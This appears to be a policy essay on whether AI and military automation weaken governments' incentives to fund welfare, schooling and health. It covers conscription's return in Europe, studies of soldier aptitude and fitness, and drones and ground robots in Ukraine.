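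Unlike welfare spending, heavy taxes on the rich did not last. The top rate of American income tax fell from 91% in 1960 to 37% today. A fall like this would follow from Scheve and Stasavage's argument about compensation, but competition between countries for investment and a change in economic ideas could also explain it. Governments paid for the continued welfare spending with broader taxes on wages and consumption.

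### Why welfare survived

The simplest explanation is that voters want welfare. In one OECD survey, an average of 72% of respondents wanted their government to do more for their economic and social security, and only 5% wanted it to do less. The share wanting more ranged from 90% in Chile to 53% in Denmark, where the state already does a great deal. Electorates have also aged. According to the OECD's *Rapidly ageing populations will continue to put pressure on pension systems* (2025), its members had 22 people aged 65 or over for every 100 of working age in 2000, have 33 now and will have 52 by 2050. Ageing automatically raises pension costs and adds voters who will punish a government that cuts pensions.

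The economic historian Peter Lindert reaches a similar conclusion in *Growing Public* (2004), the source of the pre-1960 figures in Our World in Data's *Public social expenditure as a share of GDP* (2025). He attributes the rise of social spending to political voice, ageing and income growth. He argues that its net cost to national economies has been close to zero, and that "no Darwinian mechanism has punished the welfare states". Lindert is writing about economic growth, so this does not show that welfare was harmless in military competition. But a welfare state whose economy grew as fast as its rivals' could afford as many weapons.

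Governments also still needed workers, both to design the missiles that replaced the infantry and to earn the incomes that paid for them. The OECD expects the working-age population of its members to fall by 13% over the next forty years, and GDP per head to be 14% lower by 2060 as a result. A government whose economy loses output when it loses workers has a reason to keep them healthy and skilled, even if they never serve in the military. This explains public support for schools, clinics and job training better than it explains pensions.

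The remaining explanation is that military competition was too weak to endanger states that favored welfare over defense. The United States protected Western Europe, and Britain and France also had their own nuclear weapons. No great power conquered another after 1945, so governments that spent more on pensions and less on tanks did not lose territory as a result. The risk seemed even smaller after the Cold War ended.

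Voters and ageing best explain why pensions grew so much. The need for workers explains why governments kept investing in the young, and weak competition explains why they could afford both. This case is therefore strong evidence against a quick collapse of welfare. Even if AI removed every military reason for welfare, governments would still have pension commitments lasting decades, and the people owed those pensions would still be able to vote.

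This history is much weaker evidence about what would happen in the long run. When mass armies ended, states no longer needed large numbers of soldiers, but they still needed their citizens as workers and taxpayers. A government that had closed its schools in 1980 would have had fewer engineers and less tax revenue by 2000, and a weaker military as a result. Nobody has yet seen what a state does when its economy can also manage without most of its people. Of the three explanations, the economy's need for people is the one AI would change most directly. The weak competition of the late twentieth century may not last either, and several European governments already act as if it is over.

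### The return of conscription

In August 2026, Denmark extended conscription from four months to eleven, and women are now liable for the first time, according to Defense News' *Denmark begins extended military conscription in response to Russia, Trump* (2026). The government plans to raise the number of conscripts from 5,000 a year to 7,500 by 2033. Volunteers fill almost all the places, and a lottery fills the rest. The new recruits can join a drone platoon, so in Denmark at least, drones have created a new job for conscripts without replacing them.

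Croatia suspended conscription in 2008 and voted in October 2025 to bring it back as two months of basic training. Lithuania and Latvia also ended conscription in the 2000s, while Estonia kept it. Lithuania restored it after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, and Latvia after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

Germany has so far brought back a compulsory questionnaire for military service, but not conscription. The Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Wehrdienstes* (2025), passed on 5 December 2025, requires men born in 2008 or later to answer questions about their height and weight, fitness, education and interest in serving. Conscription would need another vote in parliament, which could also provide for a lottery if there were more suitable men than places. The defence minister and the country's top general announced in the Bundeswehr's *Tagesbefehl zum Inkrafttreten des Gesetzes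 für den Neuen Wehrdienst* (2026) that 700,000 young people, including women, would receive the form.

The German government wants at least 260,000 active soldiers, and at least 200,000 reservists by 2033. It also plans to make reserve duty compulsory for many former soldiers. Until now, both the reservist and the employer had to agree to each period of duty. Under the draft law, the armed forces could call up former professional and contract soldiers for three to twelve weeks a year, according to the defence ministry's press release *Deutschland wird krisensicher* (BMVg, 2026).

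German politicians disagree about whether volunteers will be enough. In mid-2026, Teknisk Ukeblad's *Tyskland vurderer verneplikt igjen* reported that the armed forces had contacted about 300,000 young people and gained 530 recruits. The chair of the Bundestag's defence committee, Thomas Röwekamp, wanted a decision on conscription by the end of July 2027. Yet the forces grew to about 186,700 by the end of July 2026, their largest size in some thirteen years, according to Militarnyi's *The Bundeswehr Grows Despite Record Numbers of Service Refusals* (2026). In November, Deutschlandfunk's *Pistorius sieht Personalplanung der Bundeswehr auf gutem Weg* (2026) reported that the defence minister, Boris Pistorius, had said recruitment was ahead of the law's target and conscription was unnecessary for now. Röwekamp and another conservative, Norbert Röttgen, replied that the country needs more soldiers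 than that, according to *CDU kritisiert Pistorius-Äußerungen als „deplatziert“* (Gaugele, 2026).

Even soldiers already serving are not always willing to go where their government needs them. Germany is setting up a permanent brigade in Lithuania, and in September 2026 the government decided to order soldiers there because too few had volunteered, according to Euronews' *Germany to deploy troops to Lithuania after volunteer shortfall* (2026).

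These governments have concluded that troop numbers matter again, mainly because soldiers lost in a long war have to be replaced. The Bundestag committee's report describes the ability to expand quickly and keep fighting as fundamental to surviving a war. A small professional force may fight very well for the first few months, but it has nobody trained to replace its dead and wounded. Onorato and colleagues' data end in 2000, before any great power had used precision weapons in a long war against an enemy that also had them.

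The numbers are still small by historical standards. Germany's target of 260,000 active soldiers is about 0.3% of its population. Adding all the reservists brings it to 0.55%, about a third of what an average great power mobilized for war in the eighteenth century. Reaching the active target requires a net gain of about 73,000 soldiers over several years, about a tenth of the number of young people who received the questionnaire in 2026 alone. An army can find that many fit recruits by choosing carefully, so it has a much weaker interest in the health of a whole generation than it did when it expected to call up nearly every young man.

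## Do healthier and better-educated soldiers fight better?

Even a small army benefits from citizens' schooling and health if these make each soldier much better at the job. Good evidence shows that ability matters among people who operate complicated equipment. The evidence is weaker for whole armies, because countries with educated soldiers usually also have richer economies and better weapons.

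### Operators and crews

The American armed forces test applicants on arithmetic, mathematics, vocabulary and reading comprehension. Their score on the Armed Forces Qualification Test ranks them against American youth in general, and the forces group the scores into categories from I (the top 7%) to V (the bottom 9%, whom they almost never accept). Around 1990, researchers at RAND, an American research organization, used these categories to measure how much a soldier's aptitude affects performance.

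Orvis, Childress and Polich (1992), in *Effect of Personnel Quality on the Performance of Patriot Air Defense*, tested 315 operators of the Patriot anti-aircraft missile in simulated air battles, 218 from units and 97 who had just finished training. Scoring one category higher on the Armed Forces Qualification Test, which the US military uses to measure recruits' aptitude, improved results at least as much as an extra year of experience.

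In *Effect of Aptitude on the Performance of Army Communications Operators* (1992), Winkler, Fernandez and Polich gave teams of three soldiers a fixed time to get a battlefield communications system working. They tested 84 teams from working units and 240 teams of new trainees, and assigned soldiers to teams at random so that commanders could not influence the result by putting their best people together.

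The table shows what each study's statistical model predicts for each category. Few signal teams had an average score in category I or IV, so the signal-team figures for those categories are extrapolations.

| Category | Percentile | Enemy aircraft destroyed, out of 78 | Hits on defended sites, out of 28 | Success rate, signal teams from units | Success rate, newly trained signal teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
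| I | 93–99 | 53 | 10 | 89% | 76% |
| II | 65–92 | 51 | 11 | 80% | 60% |
| IIIA | 50–64 | 48 | 12 | 63% | 40% |
| IIIB | 31–49 | 45 | 13 | 47% | 25% |
| IV | 10–30 | 42 | 14 | 29% | 13% |

The performance gaps between Patriot operators were moderate. Operators in the top aptitude category destroyed about a quarter more aircraft than those in category IV, and used 20 missiles for every 10 correct kills, compared with 24. In one of the four scenarios, which simulated a battalion, aptitude had no clear effect on how well operators protected their sites.

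Aptitude mattered more in the signal teams. Each additional high-scoring member raised a team's chance of success by about 8 percentage points, and the team's average score predicted success better than the score of its best or worst member. For work like this, an army therefore needs ability spread widely through the ranks, because putting one clever soldier in each team would not give it the full benefit.

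But experience also mattered a lot. Teams from working units with an average score in category IIIB succeeded more often than new teams one category higher. *Determinants of Productivity for Military Personnel* (RAND, 2005), Jennifer Kavanagh's review of this research, describes similar effects. In one study, supervisors' ratings implied that career personnel were 1.4 to 2.25 times as productive as people in their first term. In another, a 10% cut in navy pilots' career training hours raised the share of unsatisfactory carrier landings from 14% to 24%. An army can therefore produce much of the skill it needs by keeping people longer and training them more, even if their schools were poor.

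Most of this evidence is old. Kavanagh warned in 2005 that the studies largely described the military of the 1980s, before digital networks reached ordinary units. Later research has not filled the gap. Horowitz, Roberts and Pechacek conclude in *Understanding and Managing Military Personnel Quality* that after fifty years of research on recruiting, "not much has been learned" about which personal attributes make people perform better.

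### Aptitude is only partly schooling

These results support the argument about welfare spending only if they are evidence about schooling, which the test does not measure directly. The test covers algebra and unusual words, which people have to learn, so RAND's review goes too far in treating the score as a measure of innate ability. But a child's family, health and natural ability also affect the score, and children who find such tests easy tend to stay in school longer.

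Scores differ greatly between rich and poor areas. The Defense Department's *Qualified Military Available (QMA) Technical Report* (Hall and Helland 2022) estimates that about 16% of young people in the poorest quarter of American ZIP codes would score in category V, compared with about 5% in the richest quarter. Differences in school quality and parents' income might each explain part of this gap.

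A diploma by itself seems to add little. After accounting for test scores, Winkler and colleagues found that the number of high-school graduates in a team did not significantly affect whether the team got its system working. Schooling may still have helped, since those scores would already reflect much of what soldiers learned at school. The result suggests that what soldiers learn at school matters more than how many years they spend there.

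The American forces now try to raise recruits' scores themselves. Since 2022 the Army has run a preparatory course for recruits who narrowly miss its aptitude or body-fat standards. Each round lasts three weeks, and recruits can repeat it for up to 90 days. By January 2025 about 32,000 soldiers had passed through the course, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Future Servicemember Preparatory Courses* (2026), and 92% of those on the academic track graduated. The Army estimated that the course costs $23.9 million a year to run. With about 22,600 students in 2024, that is roughly $1,000 each, not counting their pay.

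If a few weeks of teaching can cheaply make up for weak schooling, an army has less reason to care about schools, but the courses may have improved scores more than ability. The department's inspector general found that the Army let trainees retake the test after as little as seven days, although its own rules required a wait of six months. Recruits who practise a test this often may just get better at taking it. A better check would be whether graduates of the course can repair a radio or operate a radar as well as soldiers who earned the same score without it.

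Very low aptitude scores seem to cause problems. During the Vietnam War, a US programme called Project 100,000 enlisted men whom the military would normally have rejected. They completed training less often than other recruits, left early more often and had more disciplinary trouble. Some had also failed the physical standards, so aptitude may not explain all the difference.

### Who is healthy enough to serve

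The latest official American estimate is that 23.2% of people aged 17 to 24 could have enlisted in 2020 without a waiver exempting them from one of the rules. Hall and Helland calculated this from health examinations, surveys and test results, and the Congressional Research Service was still using the figure in January 2026. Many of the rest had more than one disqualifying problem.

| Reason | Share of young people it rules out | Share ruled out for this reason alone |
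|---|---|---|
| Overweight | 35.4% | 10.7% |
| Medical or physical condition | 33.1% | 7.4% |
| Drug use | 32.0% | 8.3% |
| Mental health | 24.6% | 3.6% |
| Low aptitude score | 9.4% | 1.4% |
| Dependents | 5.9% | 1.1% |
| Conduct, such as criminal convictions | 5.8% | 0.9% |

By these figures, poor health excludes far more potential soldiers than poor schooling does. If no young people were too heavy to enlist and nothing else changed, the share who could enlist would rise from 23% to 34%. If everyone passed the aptitude test instead, it would rise only to about 25%. The comparison somewhat understates the value of schooling, because the aptitude limit used here is very low. In practice, the forces want few recruits from category IV, and about 30% of young people score in categories IV and V together.

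These figures reflect enlistment rules, and someone who doesn't meet them might still fight well. Governments can also relax the rules. The Army's preparatory course already accepts people up to 8 percentage points over the normal body-fat limit and helps them lose weight. The inspector general found that 14% of trainees on the fitness track exceeded even that limit, and reported that Army medical authorities had recognized that losing weight so quickly could harm or even kill trainees. Army leaders disputed several of these findings.

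There is less evidence on how much health improves fighting than on how many people fail the medical standards. The effect is clear enough in extreme cases, such as the Pacific during the Second World War, where American troops stayed fairly healthy while disease devastated Japanese units. But good army medicine and supplies can provide much of this advantage without a national health service. Even the Pentagon is still gathering information about ordinary differences in fitness. In June 2026 it began a yearlong effort to unify the services' approach to fitness and demanded human performance data from them (Seck, 2026, *Pentagon demands human performance data from services in fitness overhaul*).

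If remote operators replaced enough of the infantry, a government could drop its weight limits for operators and gain many recruits without making anyone healthier. Mental health would probably still matter, since operators have to concentrate and make decisions about killing.

### Do educated countries have better armies?

Skilled operators might make little difference to a whole army if generals plan badly or the other side has better tanks. Political scientists have therefore studied how education affects the results of battles. They often use the loss-exchange ratio, the attacker's casualties divided by the defender's. If the attacker suffers 500 casualties and the defender 1,000, the ratio is 0.5, and a lower number is better for the attacker. The ratio measures how well soldiers fight relative to their opponents, but not who wins, because a very large army can lose two soldiers for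 each one the enemy loses and still win the war.

In *Democracy and Military Effectiveness* (2004), Biddle and Long used this ratio to study why democracies so often win their wars. They had data on 381 battles since 1900, but only 223 had complete enough data for their main analysis. They measured human capital by the average years of primary and secondary education in each country before the war.

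When Biddle and Long controlled only for troop numbers and weapons, democracies had better loss-exchange ratios. When they added human capital, culture and relations between governments and their armies, better-educated attackers had better ratios, but democracy was associated with worse ones. They concluded that democracies fight well largely because they tend to have educated populations, Western cultures and few military coups.

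The estimate implies that an attacker whose people had twice as much schooling as the defender's would suffer about 17% fewer casualties for each casualty it inflicted, assuming the logarithms are natural. That would be a substantial benefit, but the result depends heavily on the control for culture, which is measured by each country's main religion. Without that control, the estimated effect of education shrinks by almost nine-tenths and is no longer statistically significant.

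Biddle and Long acknowledge that their cultural measure was crude. One of its two most important categories consisted of American battles against Japan and North Korea between 1943 and 1951, and the other of Israeli battles against Arab forces. The Americans and Israelis were more effective in those wars, but the data cannot show that culture was the reason.

An official check of the original battle database in 1984 found errors in 67% of the 159 entries it examined. The US Army later corrected many errors, and Biddle and Long fixed others. Education levels come from the year before each war, so every battle between the same two countries in the same war has the same education figures. This leaves far fewer than 223 independent comparisons.

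A more serious objection is that educated countries are usually rich. When a later analysis of the same data added each side's income per head, richer countries had clearly better loss-exchange ratios, and education no longer had a statistically significant effect. The advantage of wealth also appeared when the analysis used energy consumption or steel production per head instead of income, and it remained after accounting for military spending per soldier.

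One plausible reason is that a developed economy makes more reliable equipment and has the mechanics and spare parts to keep it running. Another is that it can afford to let soldiers practise with their weapons. The Soviet Union, by contrast, used some of its tanks in only one or two exercises a year because their engines wore out so quickly. Fascist Italy spent more on defence in the mid-1930s than Britain, France or the United States, but its industry was weak and it entered the Second World War with obsolete tanks and aircraft.

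This result weakens the claim that schooling wins battles by making better soldiers. It also casts doubt on the link between school enrolment and victory that Aghion and colleagues found without accounting for national income.

However, it does not show that education has no military value. Schooling can help an army directly, through soldiers who learn faster, and indirectly, through engineers and workers who make the country richer and its weapons better. Comparing only countries with the same income removes most of the indirect benefit, because that benefit reaches the army mainly through higher income. If schools made a country twice as rich, and that wealth doubled its fighting power, this method would attribute the whole gain to wealth. Studying oil-rich states is one way to separate the effects of education and wealth, because their wealth depends much less on their citizens' skills.

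The battle data suggest that schools have always added more to military power indirectly than by producing better soldiers. If so, replacing soldiers with robots would remove only a small part of the military case for schools.

### How a state treats its soldiers

The political scientist Jason Lyall looks at unequal treatment instead of average education. In *Divided Armies* (2020), he studied 250 conventional wars between 1800 and 2011 and scored each army's "military inequality" from 0 to 1. He gave each ethnic group a 0 if the state treated its members as full citizens before the war, 0.5 if it discriminated against them and 1 if it violently repressed them. He then averaged these values, weighted by each group's share of the army. An army with 60% full citizens and 40% soldiers from a violently repressed group would score 0.4.

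Lyall found that more unequal armies suffered worse casualties relative to their enemies. Their soldiers were more likely to desert or change sides in large numbers, and their commanders were more likely to use special units to threaten or shoot troops who retreated. A commander who fears desertion has to keep soldiers close together under supervision, which makes them easier to kill.

These findings give governments a military reason to treat their people fairly, but a weaker reason to spend money on them, because a state can grant equal rights while poor and can build excellent schools while repressing a minority. Replacing soldiers with machines would also weaken the military reason for fair treatment, since robots do not desert when the government persecutes a minority. An unequal state with reluctant soldiers might gain more from automation than an equal state whose soldiers already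 fight willingly.

### Will AI make skill more or less valuable?

AI could help less able soldiers catch up. In the signal study, newly trained teams in category I had a 66% chance of finding at least three faults in a broken system, compared with 9% for teams in category IV. An AI assistant that read the equipment's error messages and explained each repair might greatly reduce that gap. The army could then accept people with weaker schooling for the same job.

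Some civilian evidence comes from *Generative AI at Work* (2025), in which the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,200 customer-support workers whose employer gave them an AI assistant. With the assistant, workers resolved about 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled workers improved the most, while the best workers became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell slightly.

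AI does not always help the weakest most, though. In an experiment with small-business owners in Kenya, an AI adviser improved results for those who had been doing well and worsened them for those who had been struggling. Customer-support workers answer many similar questions, so an assistant can pass on what the best workers usually say, but the business owners had to judge which advice to follow. Fixing a standard radio is more like customer support, while deciding where to move a damaged unit is more like running a business.

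AI could also leave the military with fewer jobs that each require more skill. According to RAND's 2005 review, even infantry soldiers already needed fairly advanced technical understanding because of networks and automation. The review also describes a 1987 study of aircraft maintenance at a base with 72 aircraft. With ten separate specialties, mechanics needed an average of 50 days' training. Combining the work into three specialties cut the number of mechanics by 27%, but each then needed 300 days, so the total training the base had to provide would have more than quadrupled.

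An AI assistant could change that trade-off by supplying the specialist knowledge. One mechanic could then cover several trades without the extra months of training, and the base would need fewer people and less skill from each. But if mechanics still had to know when the assistant was wrong, they would still need much of the training.

This second possibility is more likely in combat than in a call centre. An enemy can jam the connection to an AI system or feed the system false information, and soldiers who have always relied on it may not know how to continue without it. Armies therefore have a reason to teach people to do tasks that machines normally do. That reason is stronger if the systems fail often and if a trained person costs less than a backup machine.

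The military studies described here cannot show whether AI assistance would change their results, because none tested soldiers with an AI assistant. Researchers could repeat the signal test, giving only some teams an assistant, to see whether the gap between the categories narrowed. Halfway through, they could cut the connection to the assistant. Similar tests on drone pilots could show whether automatic navigation and targeting reduce the advantage of pilots with higher aptitude or longer training.

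AI could weaken the military case for educating everyone well in two ways. If it helps weaker soldiers most, an army can manage with less-educated recruits. If it leaves only a few demanding jobs, the army can fill them from the top two categories, where more than a third of young Americans already score. The case for broad schooling would be strongest in a long war, when a country that had educated only a small elite would have few people to replace the skilled soldiers it lost.

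## Can uncrewed and autonomous weapons replace soldiers?

Ukraine has probably gone further than any other country in replacing soldiers with machines, largely because it ran short of soldiers. *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026) reported that by February frontline units were often at only 50% to 60% of their intended strength. In some sectors, at most twelve fighters held five to ten kilometres of front. About 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave, and analysts put the total shortfall at 300,000. Drones, ground robots, minefields and sensors cover much of the gap.

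People still control nearly all of these machines, so how far the weapons can replace soldiers depends partly on how many people each one needs and what skills those people must have.

### From remote control to autonomy

The pilot of a remotely controlled drone watches video from its camera and steers it all the way to the target, over a radio link or a thin fibre-optic cable that unspools behind it. Many first-person-view (FPV) drones, cheap aircraft that fly into a target and explode, work this way. If the enemy jams the radio or a hill blocks the signal near the target, the pilot loses control of the drone.

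Automatic guidance in the last stretch of flight deals with this problem. The pilot marks a target on the screen, and software keeps the drone pointed at it even if the link fails. More drones hit their targets and the pilot needs less skill, but each drone still needs a pilot. Because a person chooses the target, this is not an autonomous weapon under the American Defense Department's definition, quoted in *Force Multipliers* (Rajpurohit, 2026).

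The number of operators starts to fall when one person supervises many machines. Software flies the drones and keeps them from colliding, while the supervisor assigns targets and approves strikes. With a fully autonomous weapon, someone sets an area and a type of target, and the machine searches and attacks without further approval. Some warships have had guns like this for decades, because no human could react fast enough to an incoming missile. But a missile over open sea is easier to recognize than a soldier in a ruined village, who may look much like a farmer.

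In late 2026, both armies in Ukraine use remote control every day and regularly use automatic guidance for the final approach to a target. It is less common for one person to supervise many armed drones, and drones that find their own targets still seem to be rare. Nobody outside the two armies can reliably count attacks by such drones, because a video of a strike looks the same whether a person or a program chose the target.

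Reports of full autonomy therefore need careful reading. *The killing machines taking over men in Ukraine* (2026), a June opinion article in The Straits Times, said that Ukraine had used autonomous Hornet drones against Russian supply routes "without human intervention". But it also said that the drones were programmed to lock on to targets, so people may have chosen those targets beforehand. The article said that a United Nations panel had found that a Turkish drone attacked retreating fighters with no human decision. The panel's report, on Libya, described drones that could attack without a link to an operator, but left it unclear whether they had done so.

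### Casualties and the need for infantry

Ukraine's defence ministry says drones caused 302,000 Russian casualties between January and 25 October 2026 (ArmyInform, *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year*, 2026). Ukraine counted 46,230 Russian soldiers killed or seriously wounded in September, about 70% of them (32,739) by drones (Rushton, *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January*, 2026). The ministry checks each strike on video, but units earn points for verified hits and exchange the points for more drones, so they have a reason to claim as many hits as they can.

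Most Ukrainian drone crews serve in ordinary brigades, but some belong to a separate branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces. Its commander, Robert Brovdi, said in 2025 that the branch made up about 2% of the military, which would be roughly 18,000 people, though it may have grown since. The branch reported hitting more than 20,000 Russian soldiers in November 2026, according to Militarnyi's *20,000 in November and More Than 50,000 in Autumn 2026* (2026). Even if the true figure were half that, it would be remarkable for so few people, although they depend on other soldiers to hold the line in front of them.

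Drones have so far made the number of soldiers more important for Russia, because it has to replace the infantry they kill. Ukraine estimates that Russia lost a record 68,104 soldiers in November (UNITED24 Media, *Russia’s Troop Losses Hit Record 68,104 in November*, 2026). At that rate, Russia would lose about 817,000 soldiers a year, nearly as many as the roughly 850,000 Russian men who turned eighteen in 2026, based on about 1.7 million births in 2008. The estimate comes from Russia's enemy and includes wounded men who may return to duty, but a small country could not sustain even half that loss.

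Russia keeps sending infantry because soldiers on foot can still get through. Near Dobropillya, a town in Donetsk region, they slip between Ukrainian positions in small groups and dig in, according to NV's *Ukraine's 155th Brigade describes situation near Dobropillia in Donetsk Oblast* (2026). A line with twelve defenders over several kilometres has many gaps, and bad weather opens more. When Russian troops attacked in fog towards Kramatorsk and Sloviansk on 13 November, Ukraine's drone forces hit 437 Russian soldiers, down from 688 the day before, according to Vivdych's *Ukraine’s drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit* (2026).

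### What ground robots do

Ukraine's ground robots carry supplies and wounded soldiers far more often than they fight. They completed 7,511 supply and evacuation missions in January 2026 and 25,143 in August, according to Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine’s ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (2026). In October they completed 31,398, about a thousand a day, according to Ukrinform's *НРК уперше виконали понад 30 тисяч логістичних та евакуаційних місій за місяць* (2026).

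*Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) explains why ground robots took on supply first. Trucks can bring ammunition, water and batteries only part of the way to the front. Smaller vehicles take them further, and soldiers used to carry them over the last few kilometres, where drones attack anything that moves. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, about 95% of robot tasks are now supply or evacuation, and only 2% are combat. The brigade's robots delivered 30 tons in January 2025 and 300 tons a year later. Soldiers carrying 25 kilograms each would have needed 12,000 trips to move the 300 tons.

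Commanders can also take risks with robots that few would take with people. Bidochko describes a soldier trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. The Ukrainians lost six robots trying to reach him, and the seventh brought him back alive.

Robots have also held ground, helped retake it, and taken prisoners. Mykola Zinkevych commands NC13, a unit in Ukraine's Third Army Corps that uses robots only for strikes. He told Tucha (2026), in *How "Makar" is building the NC13 ground strike drone unit*, that one robot with a machine gun had held a position for 45 days in 2025. In August 2025 the 93rd Brigade used gun-armed robots to help retake ground near Pokrovsk, according to Euromaidan Press (2025). In January 2026 a remotely operated robot took three Russian soldiers prisoner, according to Militarnyi's *UGV Eliminates Russian Infantry During Ambush Near Pokrovsk*.

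A much larger attack failed. In early November 2026, Russian sources reported that 28 armed robots had advanced on Russian positions near Lyman. Two had automatic grenade launchers, eighteen had anti-tank launchers and eight carried explosives to detonate on arrival, according to Defense Express' *Russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*. Russian drones stopped the robots. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, thinks the failure hardly matters because Ukraine is producing tens of thousands of these machines and a later attack could succeed. That is possible, but Russia can also build more drones.

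An army that relies on robots may also have to go back to using people at short notice. Ukraine says it hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026, and that these losses have forced Russia to use soldiers and armoured vehicles for supply runs again (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*). The number is uncertain, since the Ukrainian General Staff has counted only 3,213 since 2022. But if the report is right, a Russian army without spare soldiers would have had trouble supplying its front line.

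### One attack, and the people behind it

In the summer of 2026, five Russian soldiers got behind Ukrainian lines and hid in buildings north of Dobropillya. *These terrifying robots could be the future of war* (Noone, 2026) describes how Ukrainian operators killed all five without using infantry, with three aircraft and two ground robots, each armed with a heavy machine gun.

Gwara Media (2026) appears to describe the same attack in a July report based on a video from the 33rd Separate Assault Regiment. Two robots, supported by FPV drones, fired on two houses. The news site razomua.media identifies the robots as Droid TW 12.7s and two of the aircraft as a bomber drone and an FPV drone. The remaining aircraft may have been observing. These details come from the regiment, which had good reason to publicize a success.

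The reports don't include the number of people who took part, but a rough estimate is possible. Five machines with one operator each need five people. Others had to load the guns, arm the aircraft, charge the batteries and bring the robots close enough to drive to the houses. Allowing two such people for each machine adds ten, and a commander brings the total to sixteen. Some of them would have supported other missions on the same day, so this attack may have taken less than sixteen people's work.

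Zinkevych says that it takes up to eight infantry to destroy a dugout and kill the soldiers inside. The robot attack may have needed sixteen people, twice as many, but its advantage is that they survive. If two of the eight attackers died in each infantry assault, twenty soldiers would die in ten assaults. Ten robot attacks might lose a few machines and leave the same sixteen people alive and more experienced.

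Over a long war, avoiding casualties therefore saves more people than reducing the size of each team. Some published figures for lives saved are also misleading. NC13 says it has saved 6,000 lives, but Zinkevych explains that this is the number of people whom robots replaced on strike missions. Most of them would presumably have survived, so the number of deaths avoided must be much smaller.

### How many people does a drone need?

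Suppose an army wants to keep a thousand drones in the air around the clock. It works in three shifts, and each drone needs one operator and two support staff per shift. That requires 9,000 people. If each operator can supervise ten drones, the army needs 300 operators instead of 3,000, but it still needs 6,000 support staff.

| Arrangement | Operators | Support staff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operator per drone | 3,000 | 6,000 | 9,000 |
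| One operator per ten drones | 300 | 6,000 | 6,300 |
| Fully autonomous drones | 0 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| One operator and two support staff per ten drones | 300 | 600 | 900 |

The number of people needed is *D* × *S* × (1/*k* + *m*), where *D* is the number of drones in the air, *S* the number of shifts, *k* the number of drones per operator and *m* the number of support staff per drone. Better flight software raises *k*. But if each drone starts with one operator and two support staff, even software that eliminated every operator would cut the total by only a third, the same saving as halving the support staff.

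The ratio of two support staff per drone is an assumption, and real units vary widely. But small drones need a lot of attention. If each flight lasts half an hour, keeping a thousand in the air takes 48,000 launches a day. A support pair would have to prepare sixteen drones in an eight-hour shift, fitting fresh batteries and, on attack drones, explosives. Ground robots need mechanics as well, and Tucha stresses in the interview how important NC13's workshop is to its operations.

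Automating maintenance and supply would reduce staffing the most. Drones could land on stations that change their batteries and weapons automatically. Designers could build the drones from parts that a soldier can swap in a minute, and the army could scrap damaged drones instead of repairing them. Robots already deliver much of what forward crews need. If these changes let two support staff look after ten drones, the whole force would need only 900 people, a tenth of the original number. The stations and delivery robots would need some maintenance of their own, so the real reduction would be somewhat smaller.

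The kind of work would also change. Operators make up a third of the 9,000 people when each flies one drone, but fewer than one in twenty of the 6,300 when each handles ten. An army that automated flying first would want fewer people with quick reactions and more who can diagnose an electrical fault, so its interest in schooling could grow for a while even as it shrank.

### Armies with fewer recruits

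South Korea has a severe shortage of young men. Its armed forces had about 450,000 people in mid-2025, a fifth fewer than six years earlier, and face a North Korean military of more than a million. Only about 230,000 babies were born in South Korea in 2023, roughly half of them boys. Even if every boy passed the medical examination and served the army's current eighteen months, birth years of that size would provide only about 175,000 conscripts at a time. South Korea will need longer service, more women, more career soldiers or more machines, and probably some of each.

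Militaries could use humanoid robots in jobs designed for people. South Korea has had them steer a warship, according to n-tv's *So planen Südkorea, China und auch Deutschland die Armee ohne Menschen* (2026). A robot that can use ordinary controls would let a navy reduce its crews without rebuilding its ships.

China is researching humanoid robots for house-to-house fighting, n-tv reports. Its annual births fell by about half, from nearly 18 million in 2016 to 9 million in 2023, but the 2023 births still include more than four million boys, about twice the size of China's active military. If China is short of recruits, the reason is more likely that too few young people want to serve or have the right skills than that too few are born. House-to-house fighting also kills many infantry, so the government may want to use robots there even if it has plenty of soldiers.

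Germany also has trouble finding recruits, but it plans to expand its forces and has far more young people than the expansion requires. Machines could help Germany avoid conscription and make each brigade stronger, though they are not filling a demographic gap as large as South Korea's.

Humanoid robots probably won't solve the problem for any of these countries soon. In *Could humanoid robots replace soldiers on the battlefield?*, Parakilas (2026) notes that robots on wheels or tracks are simpler, cheaper and harder to see than humanoids, and that power and communications limit every design. In September 2026, Ukraine's former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov called for a confirmed battlefield result with a humanoid within six months. But Ukraine's army considers humanoids heavy, expensive and likely to fall over, according to Noone.

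### The case that people will stay central

*Ghost in the Machine*, a 2025 essay in the Texas National Security Review, argues mainly from history that Western countries have too much faith in uncrewed weapons. It says that when a war threatens a state's survival and both sides have similar technology, they escalate in ways that "only large quantities of humans can reconcile". On this account, machines stop giving either side an advantage, and the side with more people to commit can keep fighting.

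The essay also collects past forecasts about robot armies. In 2014 an American general suggested that robots could replace a quarter of American troops by 2030. In 2017 a British analyst predicted that the US military would have more combat robots than human soldiers by 2025, which did not happen. Governments have cut their forces anyway. The British Army shrank from 109,600 soldiers in 2000 to 76,950. *Ghost in the Machine* warns that governments are using uncrewed weapons to justify cuts they could not quickly reverse, though it does not call the weapons useless.

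The best historical example of trying to replace soldiers with weapons is the United States after 1945. President Eisenhower relied on nuclear weapons to make up for having fewer soldiers than the Soviet Union, but by the time he left office in 1961 it was clear that they did not prevent small wars or help to win them. General Matthew Ridgway similarly concluded from the Korean War that air and naval power could not win without enough troops on the ground.

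However, the comparison with aircraft is weaker for ground robots. A bomber cannot hold a crossroads because it has to fly home, but Zinkevych's robot stayed in position for a month and a half. A failed forecast from 2017 is good evidence that people expected robots too soon, but it is much weaker evidence about what robots could do in 2040.

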